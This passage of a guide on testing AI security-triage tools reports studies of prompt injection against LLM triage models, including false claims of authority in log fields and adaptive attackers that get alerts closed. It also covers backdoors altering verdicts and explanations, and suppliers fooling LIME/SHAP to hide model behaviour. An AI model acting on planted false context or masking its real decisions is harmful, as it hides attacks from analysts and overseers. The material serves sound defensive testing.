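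MalSets, the design by Herzog and colleagues, lost less. It converts each feature of an app into a set of numbers and keeps only the highest value of each number across all the features, so adding features can't lower those values. The monotone constraint reduced its F1 score from 48.1 to 38.4 out of 100. But under the full-access attack, the unconstrained version fell to 2.3, while the constrained version stayed at 38.4. Which version is better depends on how many attackers adapt, which a SOC rarely knows.

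It can use both, however. Microsoft has used monotone models in Defender alongside ordinary ones since late 2018. The monotone models detected less malware overall but caught some that the others missed, and in 2019 one of them was the only model to block malware on about 200,000 devices a month. Microsoft feeds all the models' results into a combined classifier. A tester should attack that combined score, because added content might still lower it through the ordinary models. A SOC could block automatic closure of any alert with a high monotone score.

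The constraint only needs to cover features an attacker can change. A sign-in model could give a negative weight to a travel booking from the company's own system, but not to a familiar laptop identifier, which an attacker can copy. This would keep some benign evidence and so avoid some false alarms, though neither study tested it on sign-ins.

Monotone models don't stop an attacker who removes or disguises malicious features. Removing features is often harder than adding them because the program still has to work, and someone who bought the malware may not have its source code. Monotone models also don't prevent poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data.

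### Changing a language model's verdict

An attacker can try to influence a language model by putting instructions or false information in the fields it reads. Pandey and Bhujang tested four classes of such text on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, with 120 synthetic attack logs for each combination of attack, defence and task. The table gives the success rates for three of the classes. For a verdict, success means the model labelled the attack benign. For a summary, it means the model left out the attack, played it down or concluded that it was benign.

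| Text in the log | Task | No defence | Fields marked as untrusted | Marked, with a fixed choice of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | Verdict | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| False claim of authority | Verdict | 68% | 15% | 33% |
| Imitation of the log's own structure | Verdict | 17% | 17% | 16% |
| False claim of authority | Summary | 49% | 44% | 24% |
| Imitation of the log's own structure | Summary | 96% | 75% | 38% |

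Marking each field with its source clearly helped against false authority in verdicts but did little for summaries. Limiting the output to a few fixed options doesn't stop the model from reading the false text before it chooses one. Successful attacks on summaries were also hard to spot. In the 96% case, none of the summaries counted as explicitly labelling the attack benign, so a monitor that looked only for that label would have missed them all.

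Newer models may do better or worse, and older research is a poor predictor of their results. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst from earlier findings. It predicted that plain instructions would succeed 92% of the time with no defence, but the true figure was zero.

Canale found much the same about plain instructions. When such instructions filled every field the attacker could write to, the smaller Gemini model closed one attack because of them and Gemini 4 closed none. Canale then tested an adaptive attacker, another language model that wrote text for those fields, received only the resulting verdict, and tried again. The text that worked described the activity as authorised or routine and gave no instructions.

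| | Smaller Gemini model | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks tested | 46 | 28 |
| Closed without any added text | 19 | 4 |
| Of the rest, closed after one attempt | 22% | 17% |
| Of the rest, closed within the attempt limit | 56% (limit of eight) | 17% (limit of four) |
| The same, under a fixed policy | 30% | 8% |

The fixed policy let the model close an alert only if the model's stated confidence was at least 0.9 and the alert's risk score was below 0.9. The percentages are rough because they cover only 27 and 24 attacks. They also leave out the attacks that the models closed without any help. If those are included, the smaller model closed about 34 of the 46 attacks when the policy was not in place.

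False context written for one model can work on another. Canale tried the texts produced against the two Gemini models on a small model trained for triage. The small model closed five of 34 attacks without these texts and 11 when the attacker could pick the best of them. A vendor therefore can't assume that an attacker needs access to its model.

### When the false content is itself data

Canale told the models to treat every field value as untrusted data and never as an instruction. This sensible precaution probably helps explain why plain instructions planted in the fields failed. But a false statement that an administrator approved some work is data, so a model that weighs it as evidence is still following Canale's instructions.

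The tool should still consider such text, because most false positives are benign triggers, and a person's stated reason for unusual activity often helps the SOC work out where to look. But it should treat that reason as a claim until it is confirmed. If a command includes a maintenance ticket number, for example, the tool should check in the ticketing system that the ticket exists, predates the activity, covers that machine and came from someone other than the account under suspicion. If any of these checks fails, the ticket number should not count in favour of closing the alert.

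For this to work, the tool has to track each field's origin even after it collects the logs. Labels such as "written by the remote client", "recorded by our server" and "found in the staff directory" are more useful than a general warning that logs may be hostile. Pandey and Bhujang recommend requiring the model to cite the specific fields behind any benign verdict. A program can then keep an alert open if the attacker could have written every cited field.

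Two records corroborate each other only if an attacker would have to corrupt them separately. A browser description that appears in three logs is still one claim, because all three copied it from the same request. In the 3CX case, the valid signature, the publisher's reputation and the clean antivirus result all concerned a file that the attackers had built into the product, so they were much weaker evidence than they looked. An empty search isn't corroboration either, though Tsegai and colleagues found that triage agents were more likely to close attack alerts when their searches returned no records.

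Software can also screen for hostile text, but the result shouldn't go back into the model's input. In *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection*, a screen flagged all 14 hostile texts in its test bank, but on real files it flagged about 17% of harmless ones and only 2% of malware. The detectors learned to treat a flag as a sign of a harmless file, and the detection rates of two versions fell to 33% and 28%. The study concludes that the warning is most useful as a separate signal to the analyst.

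### A test protocol

A SOC can run the following test on a copy of a scoring model or triage agent that has no connection to live responses.

1. Choose attacks that the tool currently catches, including some of types that its developers didn't use for tuning. List the ones it already misses separately.
2. Make a paired copy of each attack and change only the fields that the attacker can write or influence. If the test alters a program, confirm on an isolated machine that it still does the same thing.
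3. Run the unchanged version several times to see how often the result varies by itself. Then make neutral changes to the same fields, with the same number of attempts that the attacker will get.
4. Set the attacker's budget in advance. It should state the number of attempts, what the attacker knows about the tool, and whether the attacker sees a score, a verdict or nothing.
5. Run the attack with each defence switched on and off, and count how many attacks disappear from the analysts' view.

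The neutral changes in step 3 matter more as the attacker gets more attempts. In Canale's paired test of plain instructions, about 10% of verdicts changed for reasons unrelated to the injected text. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of closing an alert by luck, the chance of at least one closure in eight attempts would be 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, almost the same as the smaller Gemini model's 56%.

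Chance probably doesn't explain that result, because the smaller model gave identical verdicts when Canale reran unchanged alerts, and the 10% may include changes towards escalation. But Canale reports no neutral-text comparison for the repeated attempts, so some of the closures may have come from the change in wording itself rather than the false context. The attacker gets the alert closed either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. Checking claims helps against false context, while a model that changes its verdict after a meaningless edit shouldn't be closing that kind of alert.

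Step 5 counts attacks because one attack can raise several alerts, and closing one of them may not hide it. In Canale's simulation, Gemini 4 closed every alert for 12 of the 39 detected attacks, even with no attacker writing false context. In a later test of a complete pipeline, an adaptive attacker got Gemini 4 to close alerts for two of seven attacks, but none of the seven was hidden, because each had another alert that the attacker couldn't reach.

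Invented results for 50 attacks, with a budget of eight attempts each, might look like this:

| Change to the input | Attacks with at least one alert closed | Attacks with no alert left |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 6 | 1 |
| False context | 21 | 9 |
| False context, with claims checked against protected records | 8 | 2 |

The tool misses nine attacks when given false context, compared with one when given neutral text. Checking claims prevents seven of the nine misses. A vendor that reported only the 21 closures would overstate the damage. Reporting the average success rate per attempt would understate it, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

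The report should also include the failed attempts. In Canale's adaptive test, the smaller model classified the activity as malicious in 85% of attempts, and Gemini 4 did so in 81%. An attacker who experiments on a live SOC would therefore set off many alarms, which analysts could connect if the tool groups them by source, but rehearsing on a private copy of the product sets off none. In 2019, Microsoft responded to this problem by running its models in the cloud, where it can watch attackers test against them. That helps only if the vendor looks for such testing, so a buyer should ask how it looks and what it has found.

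## Test whether an attacker can change the explanation

Most explanation methods run separately from the model, so an attacker may be able to change the verdict, the explanation or both. *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) classifies attacks by which of these they change.

### Four combinations of verdict and explanation

Suppose an intruder signs in to the accountant's email account from a new device in a new country and creates a forwarding rule. The tool should escalate the alert and list those three facts in its explanation.

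| Verdict | Explanation | What the analyst sees |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | "Escalate: forwarding rule, new device, new country." Nothing has gone wrong. |
| Intact | Altered | "Escalate: unusual hour, new browser." This looks trivial, so the analyst may close the alert. |
| Altered | Intact | "Close: forwarding rule, new device, new country." The reasons contradict the verdict. |
| Altered | Altered | "Close: usual laptop, normal working hours." Nothing looks wrong. |

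A wrong verdict is hardest to notice when its explanation looks innocent, because the analyst has no reason to look further. If an attacker changes only the verdict, it will contradict the explanation, but someone has to read the explanation to notice. A SOC that closes alerts automatically could have a program hold back any closure whose explanation lists mainly suspicious features.

### Who could change an explanation

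An attacker who controls only the input can sometimes change the explanation while barely changing the score. Suppose a network detector's score is the larger of two numbers, 0.80 for the amount of data sent and 0.79 for the number of servers contacted. An explanation based on a plain gradient attributes the score entirely to the amount of data. If the attacker contacts a few more servers, the second number might rise to 0.81. The score then rises by only 0.01, but the explanation now attributes it entirely to the number of servers. Many neural networks have a large number of points where a small change in the input can switch the gradient in this way.

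An attacker who knows the model's internals can search for small changes that produce a chosen explanation. Most published attacks of this kind altered pictures, whose thousands of pixels can each change slightly. A sign-in record leaves less room for this because fields such as country can't change slightly. Attacks on security data are still possible. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, list one that researchers tested on PDF files, Android apps and network traffic. *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (2025) describes a possible future attack on systems that control physical equipment, in which SHAP would wrongly identify a single noisy sensor as the cause.

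An attacker who can tamper with a model's training can leave a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until its input contains a marker the attacker chose. In *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022) built the first backdoor that changes the verdict and the explanation together. They retrained existing models so that, when the marker was present, the models gave the attacker's verdict and an explanation as close as possible to one the attacker had picked.

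One of their tests used a neural network that detects Android malware. With the marker present, the network labelled every malicious app benign. The explanation's ten highest-ranked features were almost always the ten that the researchers had picked because they are common in harmless apps. Without the marker, the network's F1 score was 0.672, compared with 0.679 before the tampering, so a buyer's acceptance test would probably not have caught the change.

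The same study shows why explanations are a weak way to look for backdoors. SentiNet, a defence for image classifiers, uses explanations to find the region of a picture that might contain a marker. With an ordinary backdoor, the researchers could use SentiNet's measurements to tell marked pictures from clean ones at least 97% of the time. When the backdoor also kept the original explanation, their accuracy was at most 66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

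Noppel and colleagues had full control over training, which outsiders rarely have. Noppel's dissertation, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (2026), reports an attempt to plant such a backdoor through the training data alone. The attempt worked in some settings, but only after the attacker had altered every training example, and changing the graphics card or the order of the data was enough to make it fail. The dissertation also presents attacks that use poisoned training data to change the verdict and a small change to each input to disguise this in the explanation.

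A supplier has the most control. LIME and SHAP test a model on unrealistic altered copies of records. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), Slack and colleagues showed that a supplier can exploit this by building a system that detects the copies and sends them to a harmless-looking model, while another model handles the real records. The explanation then describes a model that makes none of the real decisions. In one of their examples, a model relied on the racial make-up of communities to predict violent crime rates, but its explanations gave more weight to an unrelated feature.

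A security vendor could use the same trick to hide that its product closes every alert about the vendor's own software. The removal and keep-only tests might not reveal this, because they also send the model altered records.

A supplier that runs the tool remotely can compute the verdict with one model and return an explanation of another, without needing to detect the copies. According to Baniecki and Biecek, experiments found that a user would need an impractical number of queries to detect the substitution.

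These are all research demonstrations, and an intruder who wants an alert closed can often use a simpler method, such as a false note about approved maintenance. Deception of this kind by the supplier is harder to dismiss, because a buyer who can only send queries can't rule it out.

### What "robust" should mean

Vendors may respond by advertising robust explanations. Noppel and Wressnegger found that researchers use the same phrase for different kinds of robustness, so a buyer needs the exact definition. One common version is:

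If d(x, x′) ≤ δ and F(x) = F(x′), then D(h(x), h(x′)) ≤ ε

x is the original alert and x′ is the attacker's version. F gives the verdict and h gives the explanation. d measures how much the alert has changed, and D measures how much the explanation has changed. If the attacker changes the alert by no more than δ and the verdict stays the same, the explanation may change by no more than ε.

The condition about the verdict is sensible, because a benign verdict and a malicious one should have different explanations. But it means that the guarantee doesn't cover the worst case in the table, where the verdict changes too. The choice of the measure d also matters, because a limit that makes sense for the brightness of pixels is of little use for a log record in which the attacker can replace a whole field. A vendor should therefore state δ, ε and both measures, and separately report what its explanations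 look like after an attack has changed the verdict.

### Score the label and the summary separately

The four combinations also apply to text written by a language model. Pandey and Bhujang found that a summary can omit an attack even when the model doesn't label the event benign. A tester should therefore score the label and the summary separately.

Before the test, someone who knows the cases should list the facts that each summary must contain, such as the new forwarding rule. Suppose the tool then labels 45 of 50 attacks correctly, but only 28 of those 45 summaries contain the listed facts. The tool's label accuracy is 90%, but it gets both the label and the summary right for only 56% of the attacks.

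This test needs few extra runs because the tester can save the explanations while testing whether an attacker can change the verdict. The neutral edits from that earlier test show how much the explanations vary when nobody is trying to mislead the tool.

### What a detailed explanation gives away

An explanation that helps an analyst understand a model can also help an attacker copy it. In the simplest case, the model's score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b. The gradient for each feature is then that feature's weight, so a single gradient explanation reveals every weight.

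Larger models take more queries to copy, but explanations still help the attacker. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday's *SoK*, a 2026 review of 25 studies that used explanations to copy models or extract private data, describes an experiment that copied a model for recognizing handwritten digits. The copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 that returned only labels. In a test on security data, counterfactuals also produced better copies than verdicts alone. An attacker can practice attacks on a good copy in private.

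Explanations can leak personal data too. Oksuz and colleagues review attacks that reconstruct facts about a person from the Shapley values in a report about that person. The attacker first learns from their own queries how inputs relate to explanations, then applies that knowledge to a leaked report. A SOC should therefore protect saved explanations as carefully as the logs behind them, including when an analyst pastes one into a support ticket.

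Withholding explanations gives only limited protection. Attackers can approximate them from the model's outputs, and Oksuz and colleagues report that these approximations preserve part of the advantage an attacker gains from the real explanations. Some attacks, such as adding random pieces of harmless apps to Android malware, need no knowledge of the model. An analyst who sees only "benign, high confidence" has nothing to check, so analysts should usually get the detail they need, provided the SOC and the vendor control who else gets it.

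| Reader | Should see | Should not routinely get |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | The reasons for each alert they handle, the records behind them, failed searches and what would change the verdict | Bulk exports of explanations |
| Customer | Full decision records for its own alerts, test results and notice of model changes | Unlimited explanation queries on the live service |
| Public | The kinds of data the tool uses, the kinds of alert it may close and its measured error rates | Feature rankings, exact cut-offs and explanations of individual alerts |

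Employees with a legal right to an explanation should get more than the public does, but only about their own data.

Customer access is hard to secure because an attacker can buy a commercial product or steal a customer's login. Query limits slow copying, but they also hinder honest testing, which can take thousands of runs. A contract could resolve this by giving the customer a separate test copy, with a log of who uses it.

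### Defences and their limits

A supplier has more trouble telling an explanation's queries from real alerts when the queries use realistic inputs. Baniecki and Biecek describe methods that draw the altered copies from data close to the original record, and others that discard abnormal copies before calculating the explanation. In experiments, these methods countered the attack by Slack and colleagues, though some recovered only part of the true explanation. Realistic replacement values can also lead an explanation to credit features the model never uses, a drawback Mohseni and colleagues identified. These methods also don't stop a backdoor, which works on complete, real records.

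A SOC can avoid artificial records by comparing past alerts. If a familiar laptop was decisive according to the tool's explanations, the SOC can look for nearly identical alerts with an unfamiliar laptop and check whether the tool escalated them. Good matches are rare and never perfect, but the tool processed these alerts during normal operation, so its supplier had no chance to treat them as a test.

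Comparing independent explanation methods can expose an attack designed for only one of them. The backdoors that Noppel and colleagues built for one method generally did not work against others, but they report some transfer between related methods and a "mixed" attack that worked against three methods at once. LIME and SHAP are a poor pair to compare because both rely on altered copies of the input. Methods often disagree even without an attack. A SOC should therefore record how much two methods normally disagree on each type of alert and investigate any sharp change.

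Customers can also compute explanations themselves, or have an auditor do it, so that the supplier can't send an explanation of a different model. But if the customer can only query the supplier's service, the supplier still controls every answer used in the calculation. It is safer to give the auditor a fixed copy of the whole system, including any code that chooses between models, and a way to confirm that the live service runs the same version. Suppliers of large language models are unlikely to hand over a copy, so a SOC may have to settle for an auditor working on the supplier's premises.

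Even full access might not reveal a backdoor. Noppel lists as an open question whether current checks for tampered models can detect changes to explanations, particularly when the verdicts stay correct. In his tests on pictures, however, training a model on inputs designed to change its verdict also made one widely used type of explanation much harder to manipulate by altering the input.

Some models build the explanation into the decision, so the two are less likely to be inconsistent. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* describes one such model, XSEC. In an attack that tried to change explanations without changing the label, XSEC's explanations changed less than LIME's, but they still changed, so a buyer should test self-explaining products too.

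Linking each claim to a raw record is the most useful defence against a wrong verdict with an innocent-looking explanation, because it doesn't depend on the accuracy of the model's stated reasons or on any explanation method. An analyst who reads "usual laptop" can open the sign-in record and compare the device identifier with the company's device register. This check can show whether the claim is true, but it can't show whether the claim affected the verdict. It can also mislead the analyst, because the attacker may have written part of the record.

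An explanation could mislead while citing only genuine, harmless records, so the SOC should decide in advance which records must accompany each type of closed alert. For a sign-in alert, these might be the device register, recent forwarding rules and newly registered phones. An ordinary program should fetch them from their sources, so that neither the model nor the explanation method can omit any of them.

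## Measure how explanations affect analysts

An explanation can pass all the earlier tests and still not help the analyst. To find out whether it helps, a SOC has to give analysts alerts with known answers and compare their decisions with and without the explanation.

### What to count

The test should separate the alerts the tool gets right from those it gets wrong. Analysts should follow the tool when it is right and correct it when it is wrong, which researchers call appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. A SOC should also count wrong closures separately from wrong escalations, because an analyst may be good at catching one and bad at catching the other.

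Time per alert and the analyst's confidence in each verdict also matter. Confidence can affect whether an analyst moves on from a closed alert or asks a colleague to look at it.

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) describes two measures from Schemmer and colleagues that a SOC can use if its analysts give a verdict both before and after seeing the tool's. Relative AI reliance is how often the analyst ends up right on alerts that she first got wrong and the tool got right. Relative self-reliance is how often she stays right on alerts that she first got right and the tool got wrong. Suppose an analyst first misjudges 20 alerts that the tool judges correctly, and then corrects 15 of them. Her relative AI reliance is 75%. If the tool misjudges ten other alerts that she first had right, and she switches to its verdict on six, her relative self-reliance is 40%.

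However, asking analysts for their own verdict before they see the AI's can change the result. Liu and Gao cite research in which people over-relied on AI less often when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. Raees and Papangelis counted 20 experiments that used this two-step method, so the research may understate over-reliance in a SOC where analysts see the AI's verdict from the start.

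### Why agreement and satisfaction mislead

A SOC that judges analysts by how often they agree with a tool can favor the less accurate analyst. Suppose the tool is right about 90 of 100 alerts. One analyst accepts every verdict, so she is also right about 90. Another accepts 86 of the 90 correct verdicts and corrects eight of the ten wrong ones. He agrees with the tool on only 88 alerts but is right about 94.

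User satisfaction is also a poor measure of whether explanations help analysts. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), Tariq, Singh and colleagues had 58 people who weren't security analysts judge emails or network traffic, with and without help from a language model. In the network task, 90% rated the experience good or excellent, although only 56% of the model's responses were accurate. In five cases, users in that task replaced a correct answer with the model's wrong one.

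Trust scores can fall when accuracy rises. In a small experiment with the research assistant *ContextBuddy* (2025), participants judged 87% of alerts correctly in one condition and 65% in another, but they reported slightly less trust in the explanations in the condition where they were more accurate.

### Automation bias

People tend to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it, which psychologists call automation bias. It can lead to errors of commission, in which people act on bad advice, and errors of omission, in which they overlook something the system didn't flag. When a tool wrongly closes an alert, it can lead the analyst to make an error of omission, because there is no open alert to respond to.

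The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favourably. In a SOC, an analyst can usually agree with a closure in one click but has to start an investigation to disagree, so over-reliance may do the most damage with closures.

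An explanation could reduce the bias by giving the analyst something to check. In the research that Liu and Gao summarise, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with solving the task alone, but can increase it in other cases.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another, but found no evidence that they helped people tell right advice from wrong. People in the experiment overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). Explanations made people follow the advice more, which helps as long as the advice is usually right.

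### Microsoft's trial of its phishing agent

The best evidence from professional analysts is a randomised trial of Microsoft's phishing triage agent, the product that closes user-reported emails it judges harmless. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, reports the results for 167 analysts from outside Microsoft, whom he assigned at random to three groups:

- Control (52 analysts) saw emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
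- Aware (56) saw the emails the agent called malicious first, along with its verdicts, its reasons and a statement of how accurate it was.
- Blind (59) saw the emails in the same order as Aware but didn't know that an agent had sorted them.

The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, of which 11 were malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono created errors to see how analysts would respond. For a wrong "not malicious" verdict, he took a malicious email, reversed the verdict and attached a plausible reason. For example, he gave an email impersonating Microsoft 365 the reason the agent had given for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. He made sure no false reason obviously conflicted with the email.

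Each analyst judged 25 emails. The agent gave the wrong verdict on two of them, flagging one harmless email as malicious and missing one malicious email. The Aware group learned that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct, which matched its accuracy on these emails. Pay depended on speed and accuracy, and a malicious email was worth four times as many accuracy points as a harmless one.

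| Agent's verdict | What analysts did | Aware | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | Judged the email malicious | 88% | 82% |
| "Not malicious", correct | Judged the email harmless | 86% | 65% |
| "Malicious", wrong | Judged the harmless email malicious | 54% | 48% |
| "Not malicious", wrong | Missed the malicious email | 46% | 17% |

Both differences for "malicious" verdicts could be due to chance, but both for "not malicious" verdicts are statistically significant. So the agent's "not malicious" verdicts helped analysts recognise harmless emails but also led them to miss malicious ones. Each analyst saw only one wrong "not malicious" verdict, so the last row compares about 26 of 56 analysts with 9 of 52.

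The Aware group also spent 53% longer on malicious emails, and Bono takes this as evidence that analysts weren't rubber-stamping the "malicious" verdicts. Total time was about the same in both groups. (The paper labels its times as seconds per email, but they add up only if they are minutes, at about 2.8 for a malicious email and 50 for the whole queue.)

### Where the productivity gains come from

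Bono reports that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. If 20% of emails were malicious and the agent made errors at the rate planted in the trial, the figure would be 3.1. Bono calculated both figures as if analysts skipped every email the agent cleared, as they do in the actual product, but in the trial they reviewed every email.

Skipping the cleared emails accounts for 83% of the gain in both cases, and the verdicts and reasons account for the other 17%. About 12% of the emails in the original sample were malicious, but after a perfect agent removes the harmless ones, all the remaining emails are. That alone would raise the rate about eightfold, but analysts spend longer on malicious emails, so the increase is smaller.

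The formula for this measure includes the share of the agent's "malicious" verdicts that are correct, but not the share of malicious emails that the agent finds. This is a serious gap, because an agent that cleared half of all phishing emails would get the same productivity score as one that cleared none if their "malicious" verdicts were equally accurate.

Bono reports missed emails separately. The control group found 79% of malicious emails. Analysts who reviewed only the emails an agent flagged would have found 88% with a perfect agent and 70% with one that made the planted errors. After he adjusted for experience, the loss with the error-prone agent was 4 points compared with the control group and wasn't statistically significant, so he concludes that the agent raises productivity without reducing protection. The data can't support so firm a conclusion because, going by the reported p-value,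 they are consistent with anything from a gain of about 8 points to a loss of about 15.

Another benchmark by an agent's maker found large gains. Cloud Security Alliance's *New CSA Study Finds AI Improves Analyst Accuracy, Speed, and Consistency* (2025), written with Dropzone AI, reports that analysts using Dropzone's agent were 45–61% faster and 22–29% more accurate. Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* reports that the study's 148 participants worked on two escalated alerts. If the tool is rarely wrong, average accuracy can rise this much even when people miss most of its errors.

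### Two readings of the missed emails

Bono concludes that people shouldn't review the emails the agent clears. Reviewers mostly agree with the agent, so checking its work takes time and adds little protection. That conclusion supports the way Microsoft's product already works.

The same numbers could also mean that review is a weak safeguard when the reviewer has already seen the agent's verdict. The control group caught 83% of the malicious emails that the agent supposedly cleared, so people could recognise most of them, but the Aware group caught only 54%. If so, a SOC should have people review some cleared emails without showing them the verdict.

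The table also shows that blind review produces more false alarms. Suppose five of 100 cleared emails are malicious, as in the trial. At the trial's rates, reviewers who saw the verdict would catch about 2.7 of the five and wrongly flag 13 harmless emails, while blind reviewers would catch 4.2 and wrongly flag 33. Each extra malicious email caught would bring about 14 extra false alarms, which many SOCs would accept. But if only one cleared email in 1,000 is malicious, that number rises to more than 700. Blind review therefore makes more sense for a sample of closures, or for kinds of alert where a miss would do serious harm, than for everything the agent closes.

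In-house analysts might raise fewer false alarms than these outsiders, who judged another company's email and earned more for catching malicious messages. Both readings still count against having an analyst approve each closure after reading the agent's verdict, which is what "human in the loop" often means in practice.

The trial can't show how much of the harm came from the explanations. No group saw verdicts without reasons, so the verdicts alone may have caused it. The reasons were in a separate text file, which some analysts may never have opened. The order of the emails could also have contributed, because the wrongly cleared email always came after the first five in the Aware group but could come anywhere in the Control group. A comparison with the Blind group would help rule out an effect of order, but Bono's breakdown by type of verdict compares only Aware and Control.

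Microsoft makes the agent and ran the trial, so it stood to gain from the productivity figures and from the conclusion that people needn't check closures. The 46% figure is more persuasive because Microsoft had little to gain by publishing it.

### An assistant in a working SOC

A trial lasts an hour or so, and analysts may behave differently with a tool they use every day. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), Banstola, Irving and colleagues spent 14 months in the SOC of a large US university. Two doctoral students joined as tier 1 analysts and built an assistant that queries the SOC's logs and drafts a closing report. For the last four months, experienced analysts could choose to use it on real alerts. The researchers compared its drafts with the final reports for 108 tickets (records of alerts), nearly all from three of the six analysts.

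Analysts reused some or all of the draft's text on 98 tickets (91%) but kept its verdict on only 72 (67%) and its recommendation on 74 (69%). A SOC that measured only text reuse would have overestimated how often analysts accepted the assistant's judgement.

Most of the disagreements were over alerts the assistant called uncertain. It gave 40 alerts that label, and analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of those 26 involved a type of encrypted tunnel that looks suspicious in isolation but is ordinary on a network where students run their own devices. The analysts knew this, but the assistant could not have found it out with any of its tools.

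The assistant and the analyst disagreed outright on seven tickets, all of which the assistant called malicious and the analyst closed as benign. Banstola and colleagues consider only one of these a clear error by the assistant, which reported a malware sample cited in the alert's background references as if it were on the computer in question. They describe the other six as judgement calls, including four in which the firewall had already blocked the traffic.

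The paper's counts imply that analysts accepted all 38 of the assistant's benign verdicts. All 38 may have been right, which is plausible when most alerts are harmless. But nobody checked them independently, and Microsoft's analysts also tended to accept benign verdicts, including wrong ones. So the field study doesn't show whether these analysts would have noticed if an alert had been wrongly closed.

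Banstola and colleagues are more optimistic. They point to one ticket on which the assistant named a suspicious web domain that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. The assistant had made up a name that fitted the pattern in the alert, and the analyst discovered this by asking where the domain had come from. An analyst can therefore catch an invented detail that looks like any other finding, but one case is weak evidence of how often analysts would.

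At first the assistant reported its search results as text, and analysts used it on only three tickets in more than four weeks. One insisted on repeating every search by hand. The researchers then had the software attach a screenshot of each source's page, which the language model couldn't alter. In the last four weeks, analysts used the assistant on 48% of the SOC's tickets. A later change to the default report layout may have contributed to the increase, but the researchers saw the largest shift right after they added the screenshots.

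A screenshot proves only what a lookup returned, so it would not have shown that the VirusTotal result in the 3CX case was misleading.

Banstola and colleagues estimate that the assistant's three main users saved 30–50% of their time per ticket. The figure is rough because it compares recorded times, which include interruptions, with the analysts' own estimates of how long tickets took before they had the assistant. Analysts also chose which tickets to give the assistant and may have picked easy ones. The people who evaluated the assistant had also built it.

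On 26 tickets, analysts deleted the assistant's statement of uncertainty before they filed the report. They may well have had good reasons, but later readers will see more certainty than the assistant expressed, which could cause problems.

### What analysts ask for

Before language models became common in SOCs, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners about machine-learning tools for *Everybody’s Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (2023). The practitioners thought explanations such as highlighted features could help them check a model, but said these explanations lacked the context needed to understand an event and decide what to do next. Some worried that explanations would overload or mislead analysts. Most saw wrong classifications, particularly false alarms, as a bigger obstacle to using these tools than a lack of explanations.

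Analysts made similar requests two years later. Rastogi, Pant and colleagues surveyed 248 SOC staff and interviewed 24 for *Too Much to Trust?* (2025). The analysts wanted a short reason tied to their own organisation, the relevant indicators and a next step. Several said they ignored long explanations and feature charts during triage.

Participants were also willing to accept less accurate output if its explanation seemed relevant and supported by evidence. Rastogi and colleagues treat this as a reason to provide better explanations, but it also means a vendor could win analysts over with persuasive explanations even as the tool became less accurate.

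The paper includes a curve in which trust rises with the amount of explanation and then falls. The curve is based on interview remarks rather than measured behaviour. The researchers labelled the remarks by how much trust and detail they expressed, converted the labels into scores and plotted the averages. Recruitment relied partly on participants passing on the invitation, which favours people with good professional networks. The paper also reports a pilot in which explanations adapted to the analyst's role cut triage time from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes, but it doesn't give the number of analysts. Its measure of well-placed trust compared analysts' trust with the model's confidence, which can be wrong.

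Practitioners now seem more worried about missed attacks. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), they ranked over-reliance on language models as a greater concern than hallucination, and only a minority would trust a model to make decisions on its own.

The explanations analysts ask for may not improve their work. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites a study by Nyre-Yu and colleagues in which analysts made little use of an explainable AI tool deployed in their workplace, and the tool didn't make them more accurate.

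### Comparisons of explanation styles

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four styles of explanation for AI recommendations. Twelve analysts and 12 students with a background in IT security each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style. One style, the hybrid, showed a confidence bar and let participants open a written reason.

| | Confidence display | Written reason | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
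|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Mental workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Changed their first judgement | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

Written reasons were the fastest to use, but novices tended to accept them uncritically. Counterfactuals led to more correct decisions but took more time and effort. These results fit the idea that an explanation works better when it gives the reader something to test.

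The study has no condition without an explanation or without AI, so even the best style might be worse than no explanation. Its "trust calibration" score comes from a questionnaire and doesn't compare trust with the tool's accuracy. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes analysts' changes of mind with the hybrid style as justified, but the study counts any change, including one from right to wrong. Each percentage for correct decisions is based on 96 judgements, and the results don't separate the alerts on which the AI was wrong. About 20 seconds per alert is also far less than most real alerts need.

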